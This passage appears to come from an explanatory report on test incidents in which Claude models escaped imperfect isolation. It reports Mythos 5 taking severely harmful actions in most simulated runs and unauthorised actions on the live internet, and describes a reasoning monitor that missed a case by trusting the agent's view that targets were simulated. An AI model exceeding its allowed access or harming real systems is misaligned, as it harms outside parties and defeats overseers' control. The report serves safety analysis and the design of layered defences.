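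Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended. It also argues that isolation can only be one layer among several and that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail. The incidents support both claims, since a network block doesn't work if people configure it wrongly. A simple precaution would be to run a program before each test that tries to reach an outside address and cancels the test if it connects.

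Some learned safeguards outside the agent would also have helped. Anthropic found that the hacking filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely, and that the filters for dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case. Although it was separate from the agent, it relied on the agent's reasoning and so made the same mistake of treating the targets as simulated. The fixed layer in Yu and colleagues' study avoids this problem by using only tool results and the user's messages as evidence.

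In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

Complete isolation isn't always possible either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. A fixed layer for such a test would need a list of the systems the model may contact and would block everything else. The instructions in Anthropic's four incidents included no such list.
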